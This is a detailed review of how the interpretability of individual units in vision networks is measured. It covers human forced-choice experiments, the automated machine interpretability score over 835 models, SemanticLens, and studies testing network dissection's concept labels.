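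### How the researchers chose units and images

The 84 units per model came from randomly chosen convolutional layers, normalization layers and outputs of blocks with shortcuts. The first convolutional layers were left out because researchers can understand their filters by looking at the weights. In the vision transformers, only the small fully connected networks were eligible, and in GoogLeNet only the last layers of each block, as in the earlier experiments. GoogLeNet's units therefore came from a narrower range of layers than those of the other convolutional networks, which could have raised or lowered its score.

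Nine models with 84 units each would make 756 units, but the published data cover 767. The extra units may come from later, harder versions of the task, in which a mistake changed some of the units tested.

For each unit, the researchers prepared 20 trials and used ten of them. They ranked the ImageNet training images by how strongly each one activated the unit. The top 180 served as strong reference images and the next 20 as strong query images. To make the trials equally informative, they split the 180 reference images into nine bands of 20 and gave each trial one image from every band. They chose the weak images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. All strong query images came from the top 200 of about 1.3 million images, or the top 0.02 percent.

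Each unit had ten trials, and three people answered each trial, giving 30 responses per unit. Each session had 40 real trials, each on a different unit. For one model and one kind of reference image, 63 participants therefore gave 2,520 responses across 84 units.

### Quality checks

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They lived in six English-speaking countries, had completed at least 2,000 earlier tasks, and had an approval rate of at least 99 percent. Each began with at least five practice trials. Five very easy trials, hidden among the real ones, checked whether they were paying attention.

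The researchers rejected a session if the participant

- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials,
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions,
- got more than one of the five attention checks wrong,
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500, or
- chose the image in the same position in more than 90 percent of trials.

They also excluded repeat sessions by the same person, and kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each model and condition.

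Of 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, 76,000 passed every check. The other 57,310 (43 percent) were rejected, 10,570 of them only because the person had taken part before. The checks do not depend on how well someone did in the real trials, so they shouldn't favour one model over another.

### The scores

With photographs as reference images, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. Zimmermann and colleagues show the individual scores only in a bar chart. Colin and colleagues, who reused two of the models in 2026, give the 2023 scores as 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues describe GoogLeNet as more interpretable than the other eight models, which include the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer.

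Most of these differences could be due to chance. Nine models form 36 pairs, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by accident. When the researchers used a stricter threshold to correct for this, most pairs no longer differed significantly.

The models' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranges from about 60 to 85 percent, also did not predict their interpretability scores when the reference images were photographs. Models whose decisions more closely matched those of people on a separate benchmark were not easier to interpret, which contradicts one of the two reasons for expecting larger models to do better.

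### How large a difference the experiment could detect

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a power analysis to calculate how many units they would need. In a pilot, members of their laboratory did the task for GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two models' average scores differed by 10 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 15 points. The researchers decided that a 10-point gap between two models would be large enough to matter in practice.

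They wanted a 95 percent chance of detecting such a gap, with a 1 percent risk of a false alarm in each test. This requires 86 units per model, which they reduced to 84 so that the trials would divide evenly among participants. They settled on 30 responses per unit because this keeps the standard error of a single unit's score below 10 points. For a unit with a true score of 80 percent, the standard error is

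√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 points. A single unit's score is therefore quite rough, but averaging over 84 units gives a much better estimate for the model. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the pilot, the standard error of a model's average is 15/√84, or about 1.6 points. For the difference between two models it is about 2.3 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 4.5 points either way.

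The three-point gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 is smaller than this margin, so the data don't show which of the two is more interpretable. But the same margin puts the true gap between about −1.5 and 7.5 points, which rules out a difference of 10. The conclusion that there are "no practically relevant" differences is therefore better supported than any exact order of the nine models. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel themselves described the 2023 averages as noisy, and replaced the participants with an automated score to cover every unit.

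The conclusion depends on the choice of 10 points. The models score about 30 points above guessing, so a gap of 10 would be a third of that advantage, and someone might reasonably care about a gap of five. The experiment could easily miss a gap that small. Its sensitivity was also planned for up to five significance tests, and correcting for 36 makes small differences even harder to detect.

### Feature visualizations in other networks

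The researchers repeated the comparison with feature visualizations as reference images. Earlier work had tuned the settings for making these images mostly on GoogLeNet. Those settings worked poorly on other models, so using them for every model would have given GoogLeNet an advantage.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the settings for each unit. They let the optimization run until it stopped making progress, then searched for the most varied set of images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. Variety matters because a unit may respond to several things. They left out the two vision transformers because they found no method they trusted for those models.

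Photographs helped participants more than feature visualizations did in all seven remaining models, so the 2020 result was not specific to GoogLeNet. When participants saw photographs, their confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for almost every model, but with feature visualizations this was true of at most two models.

Robust training helped ResNet-50 most when the reference images were synthetic. In that condition, the robust model scored significantly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, and higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. This is likely because many tiny, meaningless pixel changes raise a unit's activation in an ordinary network, and the optimization that generates the synthetic images adds them. Robust training stops many of these changes from raising the activation, so the synthetic images should be less noisy and more coherent. But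 photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images, even for this model.

The human interpretability score thus depends on the explanation as well as on the unit. The correlation between units' scores with feature visualizations and their scores with photographs is 0.46 in WideResNet-50 and 0.37 in GoogLeNet, but only 0.11 in both the ordinary and the CLIP ResNet-50. With feature visualizations, scores also tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose, which makes modern models look worse in a ranking. This trend was absent with photographs.

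### Early and late layers

Network dissection found more object detectors in later layers, so one might expect people to find those layers easier. In most of the nine models, a layer's position had little to do with its score. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 would mean that every layer is easier than the one before it:

| Model | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64 |
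| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 |
| ViT-B | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 |

Only the correlations for the two CLIP models are statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and early ones less so. The experiment can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of learning from captions.

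Because of this trend, a single score per model can also hide differences between layers. The CLIP models score about the same as the others on average, but they could rank differently if only the last layers were compared.

### Less extreme query images

A score of 80 percent applies only to the images that activate a unit most and least. To test whether people understand more than these extremes, the researchers repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images, but still took the reference images from the extremes.

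The strong query image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, the 95th in the hard version, and the 85th in the very hard version. Accuracy dropped sharply even in the medium version and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. The researchers tried feature visualizations only on ResNet-50, where a harder version brought accuracy close to chance.

The researchers call the first step a small change, but it is large in terms of rank. The original query images were among the top 200 of 1.3 million, while an image at the 99th percentile ranks around 13,000th. Images at that percentile still activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of all images do, so a person who understood the unit should be able to recognize many of them.

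Units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy at harder levels. How far a unit's score dropped was only weakly related to its original score. A ranking of units based on extreme images may therefore not hold for ordinary images. The same could be true of a ranking of models, but the researchers tested only two of the nine models at harder levels.

The harder versions could be unfair if a unit responds very strongly to one thing and moderately to another. The reference images would show only the first, so they wouldn't help participants with a query image that shows the second. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this pattern in the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units. Such a unit might have two peaks in its activation distribution, but they found a single peak that tapers off smoothly.

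This is only a partial answer, because the 15 units belong to GoogLeNet and the experiment used two ResNets. A unit with several features could also have a smooth distribution if their activations overlap, as expected under superposition. The drop could therefore mean that people misunderstood a unit's only feature, or that the unit had other features that were missing from the reference images. In both cases, the nine images that activated the unit most strongly were not enough to predict its wider behaviour.

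Because of a mistake in the experiment, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty. The researchers repeated the analysis with just those 63 and found the same rapid decline.

### Activation patterns as a possible explanation

Scores vary far more between units of one model than between models. The researchers tested two simple explanations for this, both based on a unit's activations.

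One hypothesis is that a unit is easier to understand if its activation is concentrated in one spot, because people can then see what it responds to. This concentration was measured by the local contrast of the activation maps. Across the seven convolutional networks, the correlation between local contrast and the human interpretability score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. The strongest correlation, in ResNet-50, had the opposite sign to the one expected.

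The other idea is that a unit is easier to understand if it is rarely active, because it probably detects something specific. The researchers measured this sparsity both as the share of positions where a unit is inactive and as the share of images on which it is inactive everywhere. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.31 for positions and from −0.10 to 0.40 for whole images.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither contrast nor sparsity meaningfully predicts a unit's score. This is right for contrast, but sparsity may have a weak effect in some models. Five of the 18 sparsity correlations are individually significant at the 5 percent level, all of them positive, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The strongest, 0.40 in CLIP ResNet-50, would still leave most of the variation in scores between units unexplained.

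### The published data and the limits of the experiment

In July 2023 the researchers released their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, or IMI. The dataset records the choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each response, and includes the images participants saw. The rejected responses are available separately.

The main purpose of IMI is to help others develop automated scores, since human experiments are expensive. Collecting IMI cost about $12,000 and covered only a small sample of each model's units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, the smallest of the nine models, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

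They also acknowledge that they couldn't include the largest vision models of the time, some of which were not public, although they thought these were unlikely to change the result. The strongest models in their comparison are now several years old, so the result alone is weak evidence about newer ones such as DINOv3.

A more basic limit is that the experiment assumes features line up with individual units. The researchers point out that people did much better than guessing, so the assumption can't be entirely wrong, but they accept that a network could also spread features over many units.

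Finally, the models may be more interpretable than the scores suggest, because there could be a better kind of explanation that nobody has found yet. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this possible, but reply that they used the two most common methods and that neither showed any improvement with scale.

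## Automated scores that imitate the human task

The machine interpretability score (MIS) replaces the person in the forced-choice task with a calculation. Zimmermann and colleagues introduced it in 2024 because collecting human answers was too expensive for more than a small sample of each model's units. The calculation compares the query images with the reference images to produce a probability of choosing correctly. It takes less than an hour per model on one graphics card, so the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that the same survey with human participants would cost over a billion dollars.

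One of the researchers, David Klindt, had already tried the idea with other colleagues in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). They simulated the human experiments on a computer, compared several measures of image similarity as substitutes for human judgement, and counted how often the computer picked the right query image.

### How the score works

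As in the human experiment, a trial has two query images, nine strong reference images and nine weak ones, all from the ImageNet training set. The calculation has six steps:

1. Measure the similarity between each query image and each of the 18 reference images with DreamSim. This tool runs two images through several vision networks and compares the outputs. Its developers took existing networks, trained with methods such as CLIP's, and adjusted them to match people's judgements of which images look alike.
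2. For each query image, average its similarity to the strong reference images, and separately to the weak ones.
3. For each query image, subtract the weak average from the strong average.
4. Subtract the weak query image's result from the strong query image's result. A positive number means that the calculation favours the correct answer.
5. Convert this number into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns zero into 0.5 and large positive numbers into values near 1.
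6. Average the probabilities from 20 trials.

Let *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ be the strong and weak query images, *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ the two sets of reference images, and *s* the average similarity between a query image and a set. The probability for one trial is

*p* = σ(α · ([*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]))

The only fitted parameter is α, which sets how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues used a random 5 percent of the units that people had tested to choose an α that makes the MIS cover about the same range as the human scores, and they report a value of 0.16. But DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a probability above 0.66, and many published scores are far higher. The scores make sense if the calculation divides by 0.16 instead, as the following example does.

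Take the earlier example of stripes and plain surfaces, with a zebra and a calm lake as the query images. The similarities are invented:

| Query image | Average similarity to strong references | Average similarity to weak references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (strong) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Lake (weak) | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.05 |

Step 4 gives 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.875, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.87.

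The MIS depends on how strongly the calculation favours the correct image, whereas a participant's answer is scored only as right or wrong. If the result of step 4 were 0.02 in all 20 trials, the calculation would favour the correct image every time, but the unit's MIS would be only 0.53. A participant who chose correctly every time would give the unit a score of 1.

### Agreement with human scores

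Across the units from the 2023 experiment, the MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with the human interpretability score. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82, because each human score comes from only about 30 answers. They calculated this limit by simulating 30 random answers per unit, with the unit's recorded score as the chance of a correct answer.

This agreement depends on a good similarity measure. The correlation across units was about 0.5 with LPIPS, an older measure based on AlexNet, and 0.70 with DISTS, which is based on VGG-16.

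The correlation across whole models was 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. LPIPS and DISTS reached equally high correlations, even though they predict individual units much less accurately. The comparison also has 14 data points for nine models, because the researchers tested two models in several settings, including harder versions of the task. All nine models scored about 80 percent in the standard version, so much of the spread in human scores probably comes from the harder versions. A measure could therefore reach a high correlation by separating easy versions from hard ones, without ranking the nine models correctly.

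A stronger test was to predict human scores before collecting them. Among the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested yet, Zimmermann and colleagues selected the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from each model. The high-MIS units averaged 0.99 in both models, while the low-MIS units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do the original task.

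People scored significantly higher on the easiest units than on randomly chosen ones, and significantly lower on the hardest. The average human scores were also close to the predicted values. The correlation across the newly tested units was 0.85, although choosing only extreme units tends to raise a correlation. The experiment shows that the MIS can be used to find very easy and very hard units in two convolutional networks. It doesn't test how well the score separates units in the middle of the range, or units in a vision transformer.

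The MIS also had a correlation of 0.95 with human scores across models when the reference images were feature visualizations, with its settings unchanged. Like the human score, the MIS depends on both the unit and the kind of explanation.

### The ranking of 835 models

Almost all the models in the survey come from timm, a widely used public library of vision models. They differ in architecture and training data, but all were trained at least partly on ImageNet. The researchers left out the first and last layers of each model and any units whose activation never changes.

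The average MIS ranges from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. This range is about as wide as the 10-point gap that the researchers treated as practically relevant in 2023. Most models are much closer together, with larger differences only near the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the nine models from the human experiment, the two vision transformers and ConvNeXt-B have the lowest averages.

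The best units are about equally interpretable across models, with a MIS of around 0.95 at each model's 95th percentile. Models differ mainly in their worst units. In the models with the widest spread, the scores form two groups. One resembles the distribution in other models, and the other lies just above 0.5, where a unit is nearly impossible to understand from its reference images. The four models with the widest spread are all ResMLP or gMixer networks, which process image patches with fully connected layers and use neither ordinary convolutions nor attention. A low average can therefore come from a subset of very hard units rather than from all units being slightly harder.

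The survey also included a version with less extreme query images, from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations. GoogLeNet still scores highest of the original nine, and the vision transformers and ConvNeXt-B still score lowest. The order in between changes, and the ordinary ResNet-50 falls from third to sixth.

### Accuracy and interpretability

Models that classify ImageNet more accurately tend to have a lower MIS. The correlation is −0.54 and the rank correlation is −0.59 in the paper's plot, but −0.5 and −0.55 in its text. The 2023 experiment found no such relationship with photographs, but a correlation of this size would usually not be significant in a sample of nine models, so the two results are compatible.

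Accuracy accounts for little more than a quarter of the variation between models, and a high score on one measure doesn't rule out a high score on the other. Zimmermann and colleagues list the models that no other model beats on both measures at once. Four of them are:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
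| EVA-02 small, a vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, which combines convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 in this table is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its MIS is only 0.007 lower. (Two other entries, 0.985 and 0.39, are outside the range reported for all models and are probably misprints.) The models differ in many ways besides accuracy, including architecture and training method, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more accurate makes its units harder to understand.

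### Layer type, depth and width

Units in linear (fully connected) layers have the highest average MIS, followed by units in convolutional layers. Units in normalization layers, which rescale activations, mostly score lower. The differences are small but statistically significant because the survey covers so many units.

The average MIS varies with depth: it starts high, falls over the first fifth of a network, then rises until it drops again in the last tenth. GroupNorm layers, however, show almost no trend with depth. Wider layers tend to score higher, as one would expect from superposition.

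The correlations for both trends look strong because the researchers first grouped the data, into 30 groups by depth and five by width, and then correlated the group averages. Without grouping, the correlations are much weaker:

| Layer type | Depth, grouped | Depth, ungrouped | Width, grouped | Width, ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| BatchNorm | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
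| LayerNorm | 0.86 | 0.39 | not reported | not reported |
| GroupNorm | −0.19 | −0.08 | not reported | not reported |

A correlation of 0.26 means that width accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. Some of this could be due to depth, since later layers are often wider. Zimmermann and colleagues mention this problem but still take the result as a hint that adding width rather than layers could make a model more interpretable. Testing this would require training networks that differ only in width.

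### Changes during training

The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and computed its MIS after each one. The score was already above chance before training, when the weights were random. It jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, higher than the average of any fully trained model in the survey, and then slowly fell while accuracy rose. In network dissection, by contrast, the number of matched concepts keeps growing long after training begins.

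Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its guesses. For example, blue makes a fish more likely. More complex features that are harder for people to recognize would then replace them. Some of the units with the largest drops fit this explanation, because the images that activate them share an obvious visual feature after the first epoch and a less clear one at the end of training. But the researchers don't test the explanation directly, and they studied only one training run.

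The workshop version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), attributes most of the early jump to the last BatchNorm layer in each block of the ResNet. The later conference version attributes it to the network's later layers and finds no general difference between BatchNorm and convolutional layers.

The untrained network scores above chance, so a unit can have a fairly high MIS without having learned anything. Its units seem to depend strongly on colour, so their most activating images look alike. The MIS measures how predictable a unit's response is, not whether the unit detects something useful for the network's task.

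### Limits of the human task and of DreamSim

The MIS has the same limits as the task it imitates. In its standard form it uses only the most extreme images, and it doesn't show which part of an image activates a unit. A high score can also come entirely from the weak images. Suppose the strong images of a unit have nothing in common, but the weak ones all show plain surfaces. The weak query image might then have an average similarity of 0.60 to the weak references, while the other three averages are 0.30. Step 4 gives 0 − (0.30 − 0.60) = 0.30, so the probability is 0.87, as in the zebra example. People can also use the weak images alone to choose correctly in the forced-choice task.

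DreamSim is itself built from vision networks, which could bias the scores. If it represents images much as a model under test does, it may rate that model's reference images as more alike than a person would. The ranking shows no clear sign that the CLIP-style training of DreamSim's networks favors CLIP models, since the CLIP vision transformer has the lowest MIS of the nine models that people tested. The close match with human scores also makes a large bias unlikely for those nine. For most of the other 826 models, nobody has compared the MIS with human answers.

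DreamSim also compares whole images. If a unit responds to a small detail in otherwise very different photographs, the overall similarity stays low, even though a person might notice the detail. The researchers show examples of units that people found easier or harder than the MIS predicted.

These errors could matter more if developers start training models to have a high MIS. Zimmermann and colleagues see this as a potential use of the score, but warn that it could produce models that score well and are still hard for people to understand. Developers might then trust a model because of its score without understanding how it works.

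### Clarity and polysemanticity in SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measure a unit's interpretability from the images that activate it most. They crop each image to the parts that matter for the activation, then use another network, DINOv2 by default, to turn each crop into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The method uses no query images or weak references.

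A unit's clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of these vectors. If there are *n* crops with vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and cos is the cosine similarity, then

clarity = Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where the sum runs over all *i* and *j* that are not equal. To measure polysemanticity, an algorithm divides the crops into two groups by similarity and adds up the vectors in each group. Polysemanticity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sums.

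Two units can have the same clarity for different reasons. Suppose one unit is active on five dog faces and five cars. Crops of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and a dog and a car 0.2. A second unit has ten loosely related crops, with a similarity of 0.47 between every pair. Both units have a clarity of 0.47, but the first has a polysemanticity of about 0.76 and the second only 0.18. The MIS is a single number and doesn't distinguish these cases.

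Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures with people's judgements in online studies and found correlations above 0.74. In the clarity study, participants chose the clearer of two groups of images and rated how easy it was to see a common theme. In the polysemanticity study, they said whether 20 images had no theme, one, two, or three or more. A third study tested a measure of similarity between units by asking people to find the odd one out among three groups of images. Participants found it 85.6 percent of the time, while the automated measure was right in over 97 percent of cases.

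These studies test interpretability less directly than the forced-choice task does, because participants judged whether images shared a theme and never predicted a unit's response. The researchers excluded people who did poorly, keeping 218 of 306 sets of answers, which may have raised the correlations. All the units came from the penultimate layers of ResNets, so the studies don't show that the measures work equally well for vision transformers.

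When Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to compare the penultimate layers of popular ImageNet models, ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. They suggest that this is because ResNets use the ReLU, which links a high activation to a specific pattern, while many transformers don't. The vision transformers among the nine models also had low MIS. In the SemanticLens comparison, a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard version, and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower. The MIS survey found the opposite relationship with accuracy, but the two results don't directly contradict each other, because the MIS averages nearly all layers and SemanticLens used only one.

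Even within SemanticLens, the effect of training isn't consistent. When the researchers trained networks on a small part of ImageNet, longer training reduced clarity, mostly within the first 100 epochs. They suspect that the networks overfitted by memorizing the small dataset. A penalty for high activations improved clarity and reduced polysemanticity in almost all cases. Dropout made the units of a VGG-13 clearer but also more redundant, with more units responding to similar things. It had little effect on ResNets.

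### Newer measures for learned directions

Recent automated scores mostly evaluate the directions found by sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a MonoSemanticity score, which also averages the similarity between pairs of images. It covers a large, varied set of images instead of a fixed number of top images, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the direction strongly. This reduces the dependence on a few extreme images that limits both the MIS and clarity.

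*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which cites the MIS, examines how interpretable features remain at lower activations. The features with the highest accuracy in its test stay predictable across the whole activation range, while accuracy for the others falls sharply from the strongest examples to the weakest. In the 2023 human experiment, by contrast, units that were easy to interpret at extreme activations were not reliably easy at less extreme ones.

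*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts a score from language models to vision and checks it in a user study. Established interpretability metrics for vision autoencoders did not correlate with this score or with one another, so different metrics could rank the same autoencoders differently. Even if a metric predicts human answers for individual units, as the MIS does, researchers would need to compare it with human answers again before relying on it for learned directions.

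## Whether a concept match shows that people understand a unit

Network dissection counts the units that match labelled concepts, so its score measures interpretability only if people also understand those units. The developers of the machine interpretability score tested it directly, by using it to predict people's answers and then collecting those answers. For network dissection, several studies each test part of the link between a unit's label and a person's understanding of the unit.

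### The 2017 rater study

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit of an AlexNet trained on Places205, raters saw a phrase and 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. They answered yes or no when asked whether the phrase described most of these regions.

Some of the phrases were dissection's labels. Others came from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), who had asked people to describe the units for *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. Bau and colleagues called a unit interpretable if raters accepted its human description. For these units only, they measured how often raters accepted dissection's label, and how often a second group of raters accepted the human description:

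| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human description accepted | Dissection's label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, 71 percent of 194 units is about 138 units, or 54 percent of all 256. The comparison somewhat favours the human descriptions, because it includes only units whose human descriptions raters had already accepted once.

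The study tests the labels in a single network, so it can't show whether a network with more unique detectors is easier to understand. Raters also judged only whether a phrase fitted images they could see, and never had to predict how a unit would respond to a new image. To test the ranking of models, researchers would need to collect the same kind of human judgements for units from AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, and compare the results with the detector counts.

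### Clear units without a matching concept

Dissection misses units that people understand if Broden lacks the concepts those units detect, which is probably why it did so badly in AlexNet's first layer. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures provide good labels for only a minority of the units there. Even in the fourth layer, dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people saw horizontal lines, and another "chequered" where they saw windows.

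In the 2014 study, workers described units in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of concepts. The study compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places205. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the active regions. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. For about 60 percent of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme. People therefore found a theme about as often in early layers as in late ones, so a count based on Broden probably makes early layers look less interpretable than they are.

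The human descriptions support one of dissection's comparisons. Zhou and colleagues found more units with object and scene themes in the network trained on scenes, and more units for object parts, simple elements and colours in the ImageNet network. A person can understand a unit for red areas just as well as a unit for lamps, so this difference doesn't make the scene network easier to understand overall. In the last layer of the scene network, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects.

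Free descriptions can also express things that are hard to put on a list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a system that describes units in ordinary phrases. It described one unit as detecting splashes of water, which have no clear equivalent on dissection's list.

Some of the missing concepts may be important to the network. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe the units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then removed units in an order based on the words in their descriptions. Accuracy fell faster when they started with units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when they started with units whose descriptions had many nouns or removed units at random. Prepositions often express spatial relations, as in "the area on top of the line", which a list of objects, parts and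 materials doesn't cover.

### Matches that describe little of a unit's activity

The opposite error is a unit that passes the IoU cut-off but responds to much else besides its concept. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined all the units that dissection had labelled as bus detectors in one layer of each of three networks. They ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the networks, of which 300 showed buses, and counted the buses among the 100 images that activated each unit most:

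| Network | Bus units | Highest IoU with "bus" | Buses in the top 100 for the unit with the highest IoU | Most buses in the top 100 for any unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.15 (two units) | 45 and 53 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0 | 58 |

In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, eight of the 25 units had no buses among their top 100 images. All 49 units were more active on average for buses than for other images, so the labels are not arbitrary. But for most of these units, someone relying on the label "bus" would be wrong about most of the images that activate the unit strongly. Some of the mismatch may come from the change of dataset, since ImageNet mostly shows single objects and Broden contains many whole scenes.

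Gale and colleagues also tested more than 5,000 AlexNet units on object classes. For one unit, 59 of the 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies, so it would pass the 2014 study's cut-off of 75 percent. But those 59 were only 5 percent of the monarch images. At the lower threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99 percent of the images above it did not show monarchs.

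Both figures make the unit look worse than it is. A set of 60 images can't contain more than 5 percent of the 1,241 monarchs. Monarchs also make up only about one image in 580, so if a unit were active on all of them and on 1 percent of other images, 85 percent of its activations would still be false alarms. A better measure is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class. The highest share for any unit was 8 percent, also for monarchs, and allowing 5 percent errors gave similar results. The researchers conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but they acknowledge that this depends on how selective a unit must be to count as one.

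They also showed people grids of 100 synthetic images for each unit, similar to feature visualizations, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of participants said yes for only 4.3 percent of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3 percent of the output units. Network dissection counts 49 of the 256 units (19 percent) in the same convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet as object detectors. People generally find synthetic images harder to interpret than photographs, so weak matches don't explain all of the gap between 4.3 and 19 percent.

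### Different images, different labels

A unit's label also depends on the images used to find it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, dissected one ResNet-18 twice, with two of the collections that make up Broden. ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103. With both sets, 123 units passed the cut-off, but about half of them received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Some examples are:

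| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU in ADE20k | IoU in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | television | 0.193 | 0.086 |

Unit 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation for most units because only seven of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 with both of their concepts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a concept can also score low if it is rare in one of the image sets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k images.

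Because Broden contains both collections, its labels depend partly on how many images come from each. A different mixture could also change the number of unique detectors, and perhaps the order of the networks. Ramaswamy and colleagues dissected only one network, so their results don't show whether it would.

They also tested whether people can use concept labels to predict what a model does. The explanations were weighted lists of concepts for a scene classifier's predictions, not labels for single units. The 125 participants saw a photograph and guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted. Some first marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present, and others saw only example images for each scene.

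People recognized 71.7 percent of the concepts present in the photograph when the list had eight concepts, and 56.8 percent when it had 32. With eight concepts, predictions based on their answers were right 64.8 percent of the time, while people who saw only examples were right 60.0 percent of the time. This difference is small compared with the variation between participants, whose scores had standard deviations of 24 to 30 points. Even an accurate label is therefore of limited use if people often fail to recognize the concept in a new image.

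### Describing units with several concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) tried to improve the labels by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Their search starts with single concepts, adds one more at each step, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU.

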